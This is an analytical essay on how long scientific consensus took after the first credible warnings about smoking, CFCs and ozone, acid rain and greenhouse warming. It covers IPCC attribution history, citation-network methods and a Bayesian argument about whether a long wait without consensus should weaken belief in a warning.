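The panel relied more on three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, which two groups had built independently. Manabe's group obtained average warmings of 2 to 3°C, and a NASA group under James Hansen obtained 3.5 and 3.9°C. The panel examined how each group had treated clouds, snow and ice, and judged that Manabe's models probably gave too little warming and Hansen's too much. It started with a range of 2 to 3.5°C, taking the upper figure from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs. To allow for error, it then lowered the bottom of the range by 0.5°C and raised the top by 1°C, which gave 1.5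 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value.

Charney and colleagues called these limits "at best informed guesses". Only one of the five model results had been published, and neither group had included heat carried by ocean currents. The panel mainly argued that it had looked for effects that might reduce the warming to almost nothing, such as an increase in low clouds, and had found none strong enough. A critic therefore had to identify a large effect that everyone had missed.

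The panel also thought deep water might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. People might then see no clear sign of the warming until a substantial change was already unavoidable.

Scientists' agreement on the mechanism of warming dates from the Charney report, 22 years after the first credible warning. Some members of the Academy's own Climate Research Board disliked how hastily Charney's group had worked. In 1982, a second National Academies panel re-examined the question using newer research and found no need for a substantial revision. The IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) still used Charney's range for warming in 1990, whereas estimates of ozone loss changed severalfold over the same period.

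### The quarrel over the 1983 report

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels the country already used. Congress approved a programme in 1980 and ordered the Academy to study what carbon dioxide would do to the climate, the economy and society. William Nierenberg, who also led the White House panel on acid rain, chaired the study committee.

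In *Changing Climate*, published in October 1983, the committee accepted Charney's range but thought the lower half more likely. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that carbon dioxide would reach 600 parts per million, about double its pre-industrial level, around 2070, decades later than many previous projections. The committee recommended more research and no immediate change in energy policy. It also said the temperature record did not yet confirm any warming due to carbon dioxide.

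The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that scientists had been moving towards agreement on the need to limit emissions. In their account, Nierenberg shaped the report's summary to favour the economists' calmer views over those of the physical scientists. Nierenberg's son and daughter and the biologist Walter Tschinkel replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), using the committee's minutes and letters to argue that the report expressed the view of every committee member.

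Several of their points are strong. Congress had asked for an economic assessment, so having economists on the committee was not suspicious. In 1979, a group of physicists that included Nierenberg had predicted 2 to 3°C of warming and still thought it too early for far-reaching action. The preference for the lower half of Charney's range came from a subcommittee under Gunter Weller, not from Nierenberg. Most outside reviewers also found the draft balanced, although the physicist Alvin Weinberg complained that its message amounted to "let's cool it".

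The defence is incomplete because Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that the reviewers saw or the committee's reply to them, so they could not trace how the reviews had changed the final wording. The documents make it hard to believe that Nierenberg imposed a conclusion on unwilling committee members, but the report's tone is still open to dispute. Neither side claims that the committee rejected the mechanism or should have announced an attribution, so the dispute does not affect the date of either milestone.

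Carbon dioxide had already risen a good deal and the planet had warmed only slightly, so Weller's subcommittee reasonably inferred, from incomplete information, that the climate could not be very sensitive to the gas. The inference was valid only if nothing else had been cooling the planet, but sulphur pollution later turned out to have been cooling it.

### Why attribution had to wait

The global temperature varies naturally as the oceans store and release heat, as volcanoes erupt and as the sun's output changes. Scientists therefore had to show that the warming was too large for nature to have produced alone. Suppose that without people the temperature would vary around a steady average with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.25°C. It would then be 0.5°C or more above that average only about one time in 40. If greenhouse gases add *b* degrees per decade, the ratio of signal to noise after *t*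 decades is

ratio = *b* × *t* / σ.

At 0.1°C per decade, the warming takes 50 years to reach a ratio of 2, the level at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At 0.3°C per decade, it takes about 17 years. If σ is really 0.5°C, both periods double.

The 0.25°C figure is only an illustration, because nobody in 1990 knew the true one. Thermometer records were little more than a century old and already included any human effect. According to the IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary*, the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous 100 years. In the example, that gives a ratio of 1.2 to 2.4, so the warming could be either ordinary variation or a clear signal.

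The temperature record was also uneven. The Northern Hemisphere had cooled from the 1940s until the early 1970s, when experts publicly debated whether pollution would cause warming or an ice age. The particles that form from sulphur dioxide reflect sunlight and cool the surface. According to the IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers*, greenhouse gases had added 2.45 watts per square metre since about 1750. Particles from human activity had directly removed about 0.5, and perhaps as much again by changing clouds. They had therefore offset between a fifth and two-fifths of the extra heating.

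In June 1988, during a heatwave, James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warming trend was not natural. Many of his colleagues thought he had gone beyond the evidence. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that more greenhouse gases would warm the surface, and predicted a rise of about 0.3°C per decade if nobody restricted emissions. But it said that the warming so far "could be largely due to" natural variability, and that unequivocal detection of human-caused warming was unlikely for a decade or more.

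### How to tell greenhouse gases from the sun

Scientists could not identify the cause of warming from the rise in average temperature alone, even if the rise was unusually large. A brighter sun might have produced the same average warming, but the pattern of change would have been different. Climate scientists call comparing such patterns *fingerprinting*.

| Cause | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
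|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a few years | Warms for a few years |
| Loss of ozone | Changes little | Cools |

The stratosphere gets most of its heat from the ultraviolet light that ozone absorbs, and carbon dioxide radiates much of that heat to space. Extra carbon dioxide increases this loss, so the stratosphere cools while the air below warms, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Balloon measurements showed a warmer lower atmosphere and a cooler stratosphere.

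CFCs complicated this test because the ozone loss they caused would also have cooled the stratosphere, especially its lower part. The cooling was still evidence against the sun as the main cause of the warming, but it did not by itself show that carbon dioxide was responsible. Researchers had to examine more of the pattern of temperature change, including differences between regions, seasons and hemispheres.

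Researchers compared the changes that a model predicted for each place with the changes observed. In many studies they first subtracted the average change from each map, so that overall warming alone could not produce a match. They then calculated a correlation, which is 1 if the two patterns are identical and about 0 if they have nothing in common. To find out how often chance might produce a good match, they ran the models for hundreds of simulated years without human influence.

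In 1990 this approach had not worked. In the models, surface air warmed faster over land than over the oceans, and the Northern Hemisphere warmed faster than the Southern, but neither pattern was apparent in the observations. The main improvement over the next five years was adding sulphur pollution to the models. It is concentrated over and near industrial regions, mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, so it changes the pattern of warming as well as the total.

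The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 also gave modellers a chance to test a prediction. Soon afterwards, Hansen's group forecast that the volcano's particles would cool the world by about half a degree before the warming resumed, which is roughly what happened. This showed that at least one model could predict the response to a sudden change in heating, but it did not show what had caused the earlier warming.

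### The finding of 1995

By 1995, observed patterns of climate change increasingly matched predictions, as expected if a human effect was growing. The IPCC reported a very low probability that natural fluctuations within the climate system alone could have produced these matches. The vertical pattern of change also did not fit the expected effects of the sun or volcanoes. The panel concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests" a "discernible human influence on global climate".

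These pattern studies were the closest thing to a decisive observation in this case, though they combined many measurements with models. As the IPCC acknowledged, they had a weakness because their estimates of natural variation came largely from the same kind of model that predicted the human effect. If those models understated natural variation, chance matches would look rarer than they were.

Government delegates had to approve the summary line by line at a meeting in Madrid in November 1995. The historian Spencer Weart recounts that the British delegate suggested the word "discernible" to Bolin, by then the IPCC's chairman, who proposed it to an exhausted meeting. The Saudi delegates, who had resisted a strong conclusion, did not object. Bolin told a United Nations climate conference the following July that governments had agreed on the passage after extensive discussion, according to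 the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996). Governments had already signed their first climate agreement, a convention, in 1992, before the IPCC made this finding.

Oil-exporting countries took part in the approval, so the negotiations probably weakened the sentence, if they changed its force at all. *Our role in global warming*, a commentary in The Independent from the week of the meeting, described the conclusion as one step beyond saying that the warming was "not inconsistent" with human influence. Oreskes later wrote in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that the IPCC had found "strong scientific evidence" in 1995, which overstates the panel's claim.

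This report still dates agreement on attribution to that year, because its rule for all four cases accepts a finding on the balance of evidence. The lag is therefore 38 years, though it would be 57 if counted from Callendar and 99 if counted from Arrhenius.

### The attack on the report

In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of corrupting its own review. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that someone had altered the chapter on detection after the Madrid meeting and removed sceptical passages, including a statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

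Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, confirmed that he had revised it. He and his colleagues replied that governments and reviewers had asked for changes, and that the IPCC's rules required lead authors to respond to such comments. A late revision that few people had seen was bound to look bad, but it did not remove all the doubts from the chapter. *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997) includes several caveats from the published version. One is that attempts to detect a signal from carbon dioxide alone had given "ambiguous results", and another is that a significant warming trend "does not resolve the attribution issue".

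Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger made a more scientific criticism in December 1996. Santer's group had compared its models with balloon measurements from 1963 to 1987. Michaels and Knappenberger used measurements from 1958 to 1995 and found that the strong warming in the middle of the southern atmosphere, one of the best matches between the models and the measurements, largely disappeared. Santer's group replied that the broader contrast between a warming lower atmosphere and a cooling stratosphere did not depend on the choice of years. The criticism weakened one part of the fingerprint but did not strengthen the case that a brighter sun had caused the warming.

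### The satellites that showed no warming

Since 1979, satellites had measured the microwaves that oxygen in the atmosphere emits. Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville used these readings to build a continuous record of estimated temperatures in the lower atmosphere. In 1990 the IPCC said that satellite measurements increased its confidence in the thermometer record. Five years later, however, thermometers showed that the surface had warmed by about 0.13°C per decade since 1979, while the satellite record showed cooling of about 0.05°C per decade.

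This was a serious problem for the models as well as the thermometer records. In the tropics, models predict more warming several kilometres up than at the surface, because rising moist air releases heat there. If the satellite measurements were right, either the surface was not warming or the models misrepresented how heat moves through the atmosphere.

In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found an important error in the satellite temperature record. Thin air slows satellites, so they gradually lose height and view the Earth at a different angle. This had created a false cooling. Correcting for it changed the trend from a cooling of 0.05°C per decade to a warming of 0.07°C per decade. Spencer and Christy agreed that the satellites had fallen, but found other errors that partly cancelled the correction.

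A National Research Council panel concluded in 2000 that the surface warming was "undoubtedly real", though it could not fully explain the disagreement. In 2004 Qiang Fu and colleagues showed that one of the main satellite measurements included some radiation from the cooling stratosphere, which hid part of the warming below.

The satellites had also drifted, so they passed over each place at a different time of day each year. Carl Mears and Wentz reported in 2005 that Spencer and Christy had adjusted for this in the wrong direction in the tropics. Spencer and Christy accepted the correction, which raised their trend from about 0.09 to 0.12°C per decade.

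In 2006 a US government assessment, co-written by Christy, found that the large global disagreement had disappeared, though some differences between models and measurements remained in the tropics. The critics had been right to demand an explanation in 1995, but most of the discrepancy came from errors in the satellite record, which had made the warming look too small. Earlier errors in satellite data had made ozone loss look too large.

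In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Counting to this finding instead of the weaker one of 1995 makes the lag 44 years. The IPCC raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it said it was "extremely likely" that human influence as a whole had caused most of the warming, and in 2021 it said it was "unequivocal" that people had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

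## How long were the delays, and why did they differ?

The delay between the first credible warning and agreement on attribution was nearly three times as long for greenhouse warming as for ozone loss, and more than five times as long as for smoking. For three of the cases, the table also lists a later finding that was harder for doubters to dismiss.

| | Smoking and lung cancer | CFCs and ozone | Sulphur and lakes | Carbon dioxide and warming |
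|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main precursors | Adler 1912, Müller 1939 | None clear | Smith 1852, Dahl 1927, Gorham 1955 | Arrhenius 1896, Callendar 1938 |
| First credible warning | 1950 | 1974 | 1968 | 1957 |
| Agreement on mechanism | 1957 | 1976 | 1977 for transport, 1981 for the rest | 1979 |
| Decisive observation | Cohort studies, 1954 | Antarctic flights, 1987 | OECD transport study, 1977 (partial) | Pattern studies, 1990–95 |
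| Agreement on attribution | 1957 | 1988 | 1981 | 1995 |
| **Lag** | **7 years** | **14 years** | **13 years** | **38 years** |
| Later, firmer finding | 1964 | – | 1990 | 2001 |
| Lag to that finding | 14 years | – | 22 years | 44 years |

The lags are 14 years for smoking and 22 for acid rain when measured from the later findings, and 14 for ozone and 38 for warming when measured from the first findings.

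### How far the dates can move

The lag for smoking depends on which dates are chosen for the warning and the consensus. According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered the link proven in 1954, which gives a lag of four years if the count starts in 1950. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* gives 1986 as the year when the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, recognised tobacco smoke as a carcinogen, which makes the lag 36 years. The same article mentions a medical student, Herman Rothmann, who connected tobacco dust with lung cancer in 1898. Counting from then to the agency's decision gives 88 years, but this greatly overstates how long scientists doubted the link. The agency did not exist until 1965, and by 1986 official panels had been calling smoking a cause of lung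 cancer for almost three decades.

The lag for warming grows to 99 years if it is counted from Arrhenius in 1896, and to 125 if it also ends with the IPCC's "unequivocal" of 2021. For acid rain, the lag is four years if it ends with the Swedish government's study of 1972, and 35 if it is counted from Gorham's early work to the 1990 finding. The ozone lag hardly changes, because Molina and Rowland published the chemistry and the warning together and research continued from their paper without a break. The only other obvious end point is the international assessment of 1989, a year later.

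Using the same kind of date for every case removes much of this freedom. The first official finding came 45 years after Adler for smoking, 54 years after Dahl for acid rain and 99 years after Arrhenius for warming. Warming also took longest counting from the first credible warning, whichever official finding is the end point. Acid rain would have taken longer only if counted from Smith's work of 1852, which was about the rain around Manchester, not fish in another country. The order of the other three cases changes with the end point, so a difference of a few years between them means very little.

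The end date also depends on how large a claim the experts had to accept. Reason's *Scientific Consensus Redux* stresses that the American assessment of 1990 found that acid rain had helped to acidify only a fraction of north-eastern lakes, and found no damage to forests or crops. Anyone who read the original warning as a forecast of continent-wide ecological disaster could say that consensus never came. The dates in the table are for the narrower claim that sulphur emissions acidified distant lakes and killed their fish.

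### Could citations date a consensus instead?

A panel may meet long after the specialists have made up their minds. Scientists learn what their colleagues think from papers, conferences and conversations. As Oreskes points out, they do not vote on contested questions. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to infer what scientists thought using only the citations between papers, without asking experts to judge who was right.

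They collect all the papers that match a set of search terms, such as words for sunlight combined with words for cancer, and link each paper to the papers it cites. They then use a computer to divide the network into *communities*, groups of papers that mostly cite one another, and repeat this for successive periods. While two camps dispute a question, each should mostly cite its own side, and when the dispute ends, the boundary between them should fade.

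*Modularity* measures how divided the network is. It is the share of citations that stay inside communities, minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose two camps of equal size produce 100 citations, and 90 of them stay within a camp. About 50 would do so by chance, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 50 stayed within a camp, it would be zero. The score depends partly on the size of the network, so Shwed and Bearman adjust it for the number of papers. They treat a score that falls and stays low as the sign of consensus.

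*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), by the sociologists Shwed and Bearman, describes three paths that a scientific literature can follow. Climate research moved in a spiral, with answers quickly leading to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s kept cycling through old questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists were responding to irrelevant outside criticism.

In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (2015), the sociologists jimi adams and Ryan Light compared these results with the dates of official reports. They found that the IPCC's 1995 report appeared as the divisions among climate papers were closing, and its 2007 report well afterwards. The first Surgeon General's report on smoking appeared before the divisions in that literature had closed. The citations therefore support 1995 as the date for warming. They also suggest that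 the smoking panels reached their conclusions before the literature reached consensus. If so, the lag for smoking was longer than 14 years, and the contrast with warming is smaller than it looks.

The result for smoking may be misleading, however. A summary of Shwed and Bearman's project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports surprisingly high division in the 1970s. Interviews traced it to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette. These scientists presumably accepted that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous, so the method had apparently counted a new line of research as a revival of the old dispute.

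*Detecting Communities through Network Data* (Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, 2012) argued that this is a general problem. The communities in a citation network are often specialised subfields, and two specialists who never cite each other need not disagree about anything. Some citations are also hostile. When the calculation included negative links, even a small proportion changed the communities significantly. Hostile citations are rare, though. *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) mentions a count from one immunology journal in which about 2% of references were negative.

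Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the communities. Sorting citations into positive and negative requires an expert, and they had designed their method to avoid relying on expert judgement, which might favour one side. That is a fair defence of their aim, but the method could avoid expert bias and still measure something other than disagreement.

Later work gives the critics some support. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of HIV/AIDS research, found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, except for a sharp drop after the journals began to label articles by discipline. New labels can change what researchers read and cite, but they can hardly have settled a scientific dispute. *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, a post by a network scientist, points out that a computer searching for the best way to divide a network will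 find communities even in a random one.

The apparent date of consensus also depends on which papers are included. In their study of research on children raised by same-sex couples, adams and Light found that consensus seemed to arrive later when they kept only the papers closest to those cited in court briefs and a medical statement. The network also did not show what the researchers had agreed on, so adams and Light had to read the most-cited papers to find out.

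Lamers and colleagues tried to measure disagreement more directly by searching the sentences around citations for words such as "contrary" and "controversy". They covered about four million articles, but too little full text was available from before 1998 to date any of the four cases this way. The official findings are a crude guide to what specialists believed, but anyone can read what the panels accepted and why.

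### Waiting for evidence and waiting for agreement

A delay can be long because the evidence was slow to arrive or because experts were slow to accept it. Splitting each delay at the decisive observation shows roughly how much of it came from each cause.

| Case | Years from warning to decisive observation | Years from there to the first official finding | Years from there to the later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
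| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Ozone | 13 | 1 | – |
| Acid rain | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Warming | 33 to 38 | 0 to 5 | 6 to 11 |

The four lags add up to 72 years. Between 59 and 64 of those years passed before the decisive observations, so waiting for evidence took up more than four-fifths of the total. Warming accounts for most of the total, but without it the share is still about three-quarters. If the later findings are used as end points, the share falls to roughly two-thirds.

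This result follows partly from the definition. An observation counts as decisive only if it persuades an assessment body, so it will usually come shortly before a finding. If a stubborn panel ignored good evidence for ten years and then accepted slightly better evidence, all ten years would count as time spent waiting for evidence.

It is therefore better to ask whether the evidence changed much while the experts waited, as it did for ozone and warming. In 1986, winds and solar activity were still plausible explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole, and only measurements inside it could rule them out. By 1990, climate researchers had looked for the predicted pattern of warming but had not found it. A panel that blamed CFCs in 1986, or greenhouse gases in 1990, would have been right but could not have shown why the other explanations were wrong.

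The evidence on smoking changed much less between 1957 and 1964, and the joint British and Scandinavian programme on acid rain left the main Norwegian conclusions unchanged in 1990. In both cases one official body had already accepted the claim, and most of the delay came from the time it took to convince the others.

Some of the wait for evidence was time before anyone started collecting it. Four years passed between Odén's report and the start of the OECD's measurements, almost half the time from his report to a decisive result on transport. The OECD committee had nearly refused to investigate. By contrast, Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa the year after Revelle and Suess published, and Doll and Hill had enrolled their doctors by 1952.

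### Why some disputes lasted longer

Doll and Hill's patients already had cancer, and fish had been disappearing from Norwegian rivers for decades before Odén wrote about them. Molina and Rowland, like Revelle and Suess, were warning of something nobody had yet observed. By the common rule, acceptance took 7 years for smoking and 13 for acid rain, where the damage came first, compared with 14 for ozone and 38 for greenhouse warming, where the theory came first. Asbestosis, where workers were sick from the start, took six. This suggests that warnings are accepted sooner when the damage is already visible, but the pattern partly depends on the choice of 1981 for acid rain. With 1990 as the end point, acid rain took eight years longer than ozone.

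The slow onset of harm lengthens the lag between warning and consensus only if the warning comes first. Lung cancer became epidemic about 25 years after mass cigarette smoking spread, according to *This is not a pipe*. Most of those years had passed by 1950, so the slow onset delayed the warning much more than its acceptance. Slow onset did affect the lag for warming, because the oceans were still holding back the rise in surface temperature after 1957. It explains little of the ozone delay. Ozone over Halley Bay began to fall in about 1975, a year after the warning, but nobody published the loss for another ten years.

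#### The size of the signal

A stronger signal makes a rival explanation harder to defend. Men who smoked died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of men who did not, whereas in 1990 the warming of the previous century might still have been within the range of natural variation. These two cases differ in many other ways, so a comparison within a single case is more informative.

In a single report, the Ozone Trends Panel firmly blamed chlorine for the large Antarctic ozone loss but was more tentative about the much smaller loss in the north. The same members judged the same gases in both cases.

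The Surgeon General's 1964 committee rejected the evidence that smoking caused cancers of the oesophagus and bladder, for which the differences in risk were smaller than for lung cancer. By the time of the 1982 report, the odds ratio that Parascandola and colleagues calculated from all the case-control studies had risen from 2.4 to 3.1 for oesophageal cancer, and the Surgeon General accepted smoking as a cause. For bladder cancer the ratio had fallen from 2.3 to 2.0, and the Surgeon General still found the evidence insufficient, although all eight cohort studies now linked the disease with smoking. Tobacco companies had as much reason to dispute one link as the other, so their opposition cannot easily explain why the verdicts differed.

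#### Instruments and where to point them

How strong a signal looks depends on where people measure it. Santer, the lead author of the IPCC's disputed 1995 chapter, returned to the question of detection thirty years later with Solomon and other colleagues. *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* asks when scientists could have detected that influence if they had had today's models and measuring equipment in 1860. Santer told KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, that they could have identified the cooling of the stratosphere "with high confidence" within 25 years. Carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 50 between 2000 and 2025.

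On this estimate, the signal was present by about 1885, before Arrhenius had published his calculation and 110 years before the IPCC's finding. Nobody could have detected it then, because there were no weather balloons or satellites, and no climate models to estimate how much the stratosphere varies naturally. But it shows that the long delay had causes besides the time the planet took to warm. Near the ground, natural variability hides the trend and the oceans slow it down. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* gives the same two reasons for looking to the stratosphere for the first signs that emission cuts are working.

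Human influence on ozone also began before anyone was looking for it. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the decade before Molina and Rowland's warning. Even after the warning, official estimates covered the global average and not the Antarctic.

A lack of instruments explains little of the delay over acid rain or smoking. Egnér's rain network was already running when Odén needed it, and the smoking studies required only questionnaires, hospital records and death certificates. Doctors were slow to accept the smoking studies because they at first lacked confidence in statistics.

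#### Experiments

Rapid agreement did not depend mainly on experiments. Smoking had the weakest experimental evidence of the four, because researchers could not assign people to smoke and had largely failed to give laboratory animals lung cancer, yet it had the shortest lag. Acid rain researchers could treat whole lakes and hillsides, but most of the evidence from those experiments came after the American panel made its finding in 1981, and it was more useful for answering those who still disagreed.

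Laboratory work sped up agreement on mechanism. Chemists could measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone, and a panel accepted the theory after two years. Physicists had also measured how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, but the strength of the warming depended on clouds, water vapour and oceans, which no laboratory could reproduce. Agreement on the warming mechanism took 22 years.

#### Organised doubt

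Industries and political groups opposed to regulation have tried to make settled science look uncertain. Light (2022) describes how prominent scientists lent their names and status to contrarian positions in debates about tobacco, acid rain and climate change. Such campaigns can delay regulation and confuse the public for decades, but this does not establish whether they also delayed the official findings.

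The tobacco campaign is the best documented, and tobacco has the shortest lag. *This is not a pipe* dates the start of the companies' counter-attack to about 1953, when the public was starting to hear about the danger. Two official bodies found against cigarettes four years later. The companies may have had more effect between 1957 and 1964, but official reluctance to take up the subject also contributed to that delay. On warming, Seitz attacked the IPCC after the 1995 finding.

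Researchers disagree about the industry's effect on the scientific literature. In Skeptical Science's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, John Cook attributes the long cycles in Shwed and Bearman's smoking data to research funded by tobacco companies. He argues that researchers can easily design a smoking study that finds no significant effect, but that public measurements and well-established physics make this much harder in climate science. Fossil fuel companies therefore put more effort into public relations.

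Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, found that scientists' work with the industry on a less hazardous cigarette in the 1970s led them towards discovering the dangers of passive smoking. Cook's explanation may still hold for the 1950s, but much of the apparent dispute in the 1970s seems to have come from research that eventually produced more evidence against tobacco.

#### Whether a panel already existed

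The International Ozone Trends Panel had been at work for ten months when the aircraft took off for Antarctica in August 1987, so it could judge the results almost immediately. The United States had no such panel on smoking in 1961, when four health organisations wrote to President Kennedy. The Surgeon General's committee first met on 9 November 1962 and published its report 14 months later, but the government had taken even longer to appoint it.

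Findings may also have to wait for a standing panel's next scheduled report. The IPCC published its main assessments in 1990, 1995 and 2001, so evidence that just missed one might not be assessed for another five or six years. This could have shifted the date of consensus on warming by a few years, but it cannot account for much of the 38-year lag.

A combination of the signal's size and the difficulty of observing it best fits the differences between the cases. Organised doubt and the lack of a panel mattered more after the main evidence was available. Four cases are too few for a statistical test, and their features overlap. Warming had a weak signal, a slow onset and poor early measurements, so nobody can tell from these histories how much of its 38-year delay was due to each.

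### Twelve contaminants

A larger sample might show whether delays of this length are typical. In *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis*, Halden examined more than 143,000 publications on 12 contaminants, including the pesticide DDT, the solvent trichloroethylene and the infectious proteins called prions. He measured concern by the number of papers published each year. For the ten contaminants whose paper counts had already peaked, the rise to the peak took an average of 14.1 years, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

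Halden's figure is close to the 14 years for ozone, and for smoking if consensus came in 1964, but his start and end points are different. He starts counting when publications take off, which requires at least four annual increases within five years and average growth of at least 17% a year. For DDT that was 1961, but some people were worried earlier, since the US Department of Agriculture had banned spraying near water on some of its land in 1957. He stops counting when publications peak, which may happen because scientists disagree, because they have just agreed, or because a new instrument has made the work easier.

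Instruments affected the timing. Chemists overlooked pollution from triclocarban, an antibacterial ingredient in soap, for almost half a century, until a simple way to detect it appeared in 2004. Around 2000, new techniques lowered the smallest detectable concentration of perchlorate, a component of rocket fuel, from hundreds of parts per billion to less than one. Better measurement could also reduce concern. Before 2001, tests often misidentified other petrol compounds as the additive MTBE, so national databases overstated the contamination.

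Halden used a convenience sample of substances that had attracted much attention. A contaminant that scientists studied briefly and then dropped was unlikely to be included, and the average left out the two substances that had not yet peaked. He still used the pattern to make forecasts. Publications on microplastics took off in 2008, so he added 14 years and predicted a peak in 2022, give or take four years.

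Halden did not measure the time to action, although the university's announcement, ASU News' *Study charts chemicals for potential health concerns*, described the 14 years as the time to "the height of concern and appropriate action". In his examples, the timing of regulation varied relative to the peak in publications. The United States banned most uses of DDT in the year when publications peaked. It regulated trichloroacetic acid, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water, before the second peak in 2009. Papers on the solvent 1,4-dioxane also peaked in 2009, and five years later there was still no federal limit for it in drinking water.

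One of the 12 histories includes enough official dates to compare with the four main cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified trichloroethylene as a "probable human carcinogen" in 1987 and began a reassessment in 1989. Its 2001 draft called the solvent "highly likely" to cause cancer. The final version, which identified it as carcinogenic to humans, appeared in 2011, six years after publications had peaked and 12 years after California's environmental agency had reached the same conclusion. Halden does not say how much the evidence improved in those 12 years, but the EPA's lag behind California was similar in length to the wait between the first official finding on acid rain and the end of British resistance.

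## Does a long wait without consensus count against a warning?

People draw opposite conclusions from these delays. Some argue that true warnings waited 14, 22 or even 38 years for official agreement, so the lack of agreement about a newer danger, such as advanced AI, proves nothing. Others reply that all four true warnings eventually won agreement, while a *false alarm*, a warning that later evidence shows to be wrong, presumably never does. On this view, each further year without agreement should make a warning less believable.

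Both arguments concern how to revise a belief while waiting for something that may never come. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied an everyday version of this problem in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. A tourist is waiting late at night at a bus stop with no timetable, in a city where 60% of the routes still run at that hour. If this route does, a bus will come within half an hour and is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals.

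Of 100 tourists at 100 such stops, 60 will get a bus. After 15 minutes, half of those buses have come. That leaves 30 tourists whose bus is still on its way and 40 who will never get one, so the chance that a waiting tourist will get a bus has fallen from 60% to 30 in 70, or 43%. After 25 minutes, only ten buses are still to come, and the chance is 10 in 50, or 20%.

*Bayes' rule* is the general form of this calculation. Applied to a warning that is still waiting for consensus, it is

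belief = *p* × *s* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

Here *p* is the initial probability that the warning is true, *s* is the share of true warnings that would still be waiting for consensus after this long, and *f* is the share of false alarms that would. If false alarms never win consensus and nothing else ends their wait, *f* is 1.

### Belief after 12, 18 and 60 years

Suppose a warning starts with a 20% chance of being true, a figure chosen only for illustration. The lags are 14 years for smoking, 14 for ozone, 22 for acid rain and 38 for warming. The lags for smoking and acid rain use the later, firmer findings.

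| Years since the warning | True cases still waiting | Belief that the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 of 4 | 20% |
| 18 | 2 of 4 | 11% |
| 30 | 1 of 4 | 6% |
| 60 | 0 of 4 | 0% |

A 12-year wait without consensus doesn't change the chance that a warning is true, because none of the true warnings had won consensus by then either. An 18-year wait lowers that chance, because half of the true warnings had won consensus by then. If 20 of 100 warnings were true and no false alarm had won consensus, 10 true warnings and 80 false alarms would still be waiting at year 18. The chance that any one of them is true would have fallen from 20 in 100 to 10 in 90.

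Most people find this kind of reasoning hard. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about the bus and about a similar search for a letter in a desk, and nobody got every number right. In 43 of the 122 answers, students assumed that the overall chance stayed the same however long the search went on. Anyone who says that a long wait without consensus proves nothing is making the same assumption. In another 38 answers, students assumed that each drawer or interval kept its original chance. For the bus, this means subtracting ten percentage points every five minutes, which gives 10% after 25 minutes instead of the correct 20%. Someone who lowers their confidence in a warning by a fixed amount each year can become too doubtful of it in the same way.

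The chance that the bus will come in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 20% during the wait, while the chance that it will come at all falls. Only 12 of the students recognised that these two chances move in opposite directions. Something similar can happen with warnings. Between years 18 and 30 in the example, belief falls by almost half, but the chance of official agreement within the next ten years stays at about 6%. A fall in belief is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for evidence.

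### Why belief should not fall to zero

The result for year 60 is absurd. It means the warning is certainly false, based only on the fact that none of four earlier warnings took longer than 38 years. The same calculation in 1991 would have used three completed cases, the longest of which took 22 years. The warning about greenhouse warming was then 34 years old, so the formula would have given it no chance of being true, four years before the IPCC's finding. New evidence also can't raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by a factor for the evidence, and the result is always zero.

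The statistician Bruce Hill proposed a more cautious rule, which *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) sets out. If there are *n* past observations, they divide the scale into *n* + 1 gaps, and the next observation has an equal chance of falling in each. Four lags make five gaps, so the next true warning has a one-in-five chance of taking longer than 38 years. Just after year 38, belief is then

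0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%.

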